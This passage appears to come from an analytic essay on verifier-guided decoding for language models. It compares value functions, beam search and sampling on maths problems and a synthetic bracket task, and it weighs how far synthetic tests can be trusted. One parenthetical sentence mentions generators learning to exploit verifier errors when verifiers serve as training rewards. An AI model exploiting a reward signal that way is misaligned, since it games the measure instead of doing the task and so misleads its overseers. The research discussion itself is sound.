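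The verifier helped in every setting with a single solution, often by more than ten percentage points, but its advantage shrank and then reversed as the number of solutions grew. The table shows the change in coverage for DeepSeekMath with a value function as the verifier, on the two hardest levels of a standard set of competition problems. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the training data excluded problems of that level.

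| Problems | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, familiar | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, familiar | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The unfamiliar levels were new to both the generator and the verifier, which is the test that the bracket papers left out. On the hardest problems almost nothing remained of the benefit. (A verifier that judged individual steps gave a less regular picture. Its benefit with one solution fell from 13.5 to 8.1 points on level 4 but rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on level 5.)

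Beam search led with one solution, but it generated about eight times as much text for each finished solution. Coverage favours independent sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. Somebody without the answer key would still have to pick out the right one, probably with a verifier.

Yu and colleagues also found that 77% to 89% of failed searches had a step where some partial solutions could still have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked them all too low to survive. Beam search can't return to a partial solution it has dropped. Backtracking might recover some of them, but the bracket papers don't test it on long reasoning.

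Beam search itself may be part of the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which it fails even with an exact value function. Each string has 32 random bits. Strings that start with 1 earn a reward of 1/32,768. Strings that start with 0 earn a reward of 1 if their last 16 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after a 1 is twice the average after a 0, so unless beam search can keep more than 32,768 candidates, it drops every string that starts with 0 and ends up with a reward of 1/32,768. A decoder that samples strings in proportion to their reward earns a reward of 1 a third of the time.

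*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains its value function on 2.5 million solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning models, about 250 times as many as the 10,000 completions used for each bracket value function. The decoder combines this value function with beam search over blocks of tokens. As in the bracket experiments, the value function learns from finished outputs, but the decoder doesn't backtrack.

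Stronger generators can also make an existing verifier less useful. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier with no answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The bracket verifier seemed to have the same weakness, since it rejected difficult prefixes whether or not they contained an error. (Developers also use verifiers as rewards in training, where, according to Gupta and Joshi, the most harmful errors are those that the generator can learn to exploit.)

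### How far to trust a synthetic test

The best argument for the bracket task is that it can show why a decoder works. On 10,000 bracket prompts, the full method beat nucleus sampling by more than 11 standard errors. On code, the difference was 1.2 standard errors, or 2.8 on the more generous reading, so there may be no real difference to explain. With brackets, one can look up the probability that the generator gave to each wrong token, remove one part of the decoder, and see how the error count changes. This kind of analysis showed the importance of greedy refilling.

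Some findings from brackets also appeared in other settings. Block best-of-N sometimes kept returning the same few strings on brackets, and on code its score fell as the number of candidates grew, probably for the same reason. VGB also produced better proportions with Qwen, though less clearly than on brackets.

Supporters can add that brackets are an easy case, because the labels are perfect, the outputs are short, and nearly all the errors are alike. A learned verifier that struggles with brackets is unlikely to do better on essays, so on this view failures on brackets are more informative than successes.

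The CodeLlama results weaken that argument. Greedy refilling made no measurable difference on code, although the bracket results alone would have suggested that the verifier is useless without it. Greedy decoding scored 0.013 on code, because the task rewards variety, although the bracket results might have suggested that it handles difficult prompts well. Brackets differ from practical tasks in kind, not just in difficulty, because a bracket prompt often has only one or a few valid completions. A failure on brackets can therefore be as misleading as a success.

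A more basic objection is that the bracket task leaves out the reason for training a verifier. Practical verifiers have to judge things for which nobody has a reliable rule, and much of the difficulty lies in getting good labels and knowing when the verifier is wrong. The bracket task's perfect labels remove that difficulty. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this is where practical systems fail, because in most of their unsuccessful searches, the verifier discarded good partial solutions.

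The objection is convincing about the size of any benefit. No one could have predicted from the bracket results that a verifier's advantage on maths problems would turn into a loss of 20 or 30 points with more samples. The objection is less convincing about mechanisms such as error amplification, which follow from how a decoder combines its scores, whatever the text is about. A task with exact answers is the right place to start studying those mechanisms.

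Experimenters could make the bracket task more like practical ones by changing one property at a time. They could flip 20% of the verifier's training labels to match the error rate in PRM800K, lengthen the strings from 32 brackets to 384, or withhold the generator's activations from the verifier. They could still use the exact checker for scoring, and so count every missed error and false alarm. If the verifier stopped helping when a fifth of its training labels were wrong, there would be little reason to expect it to help on maths solutions with human labels.
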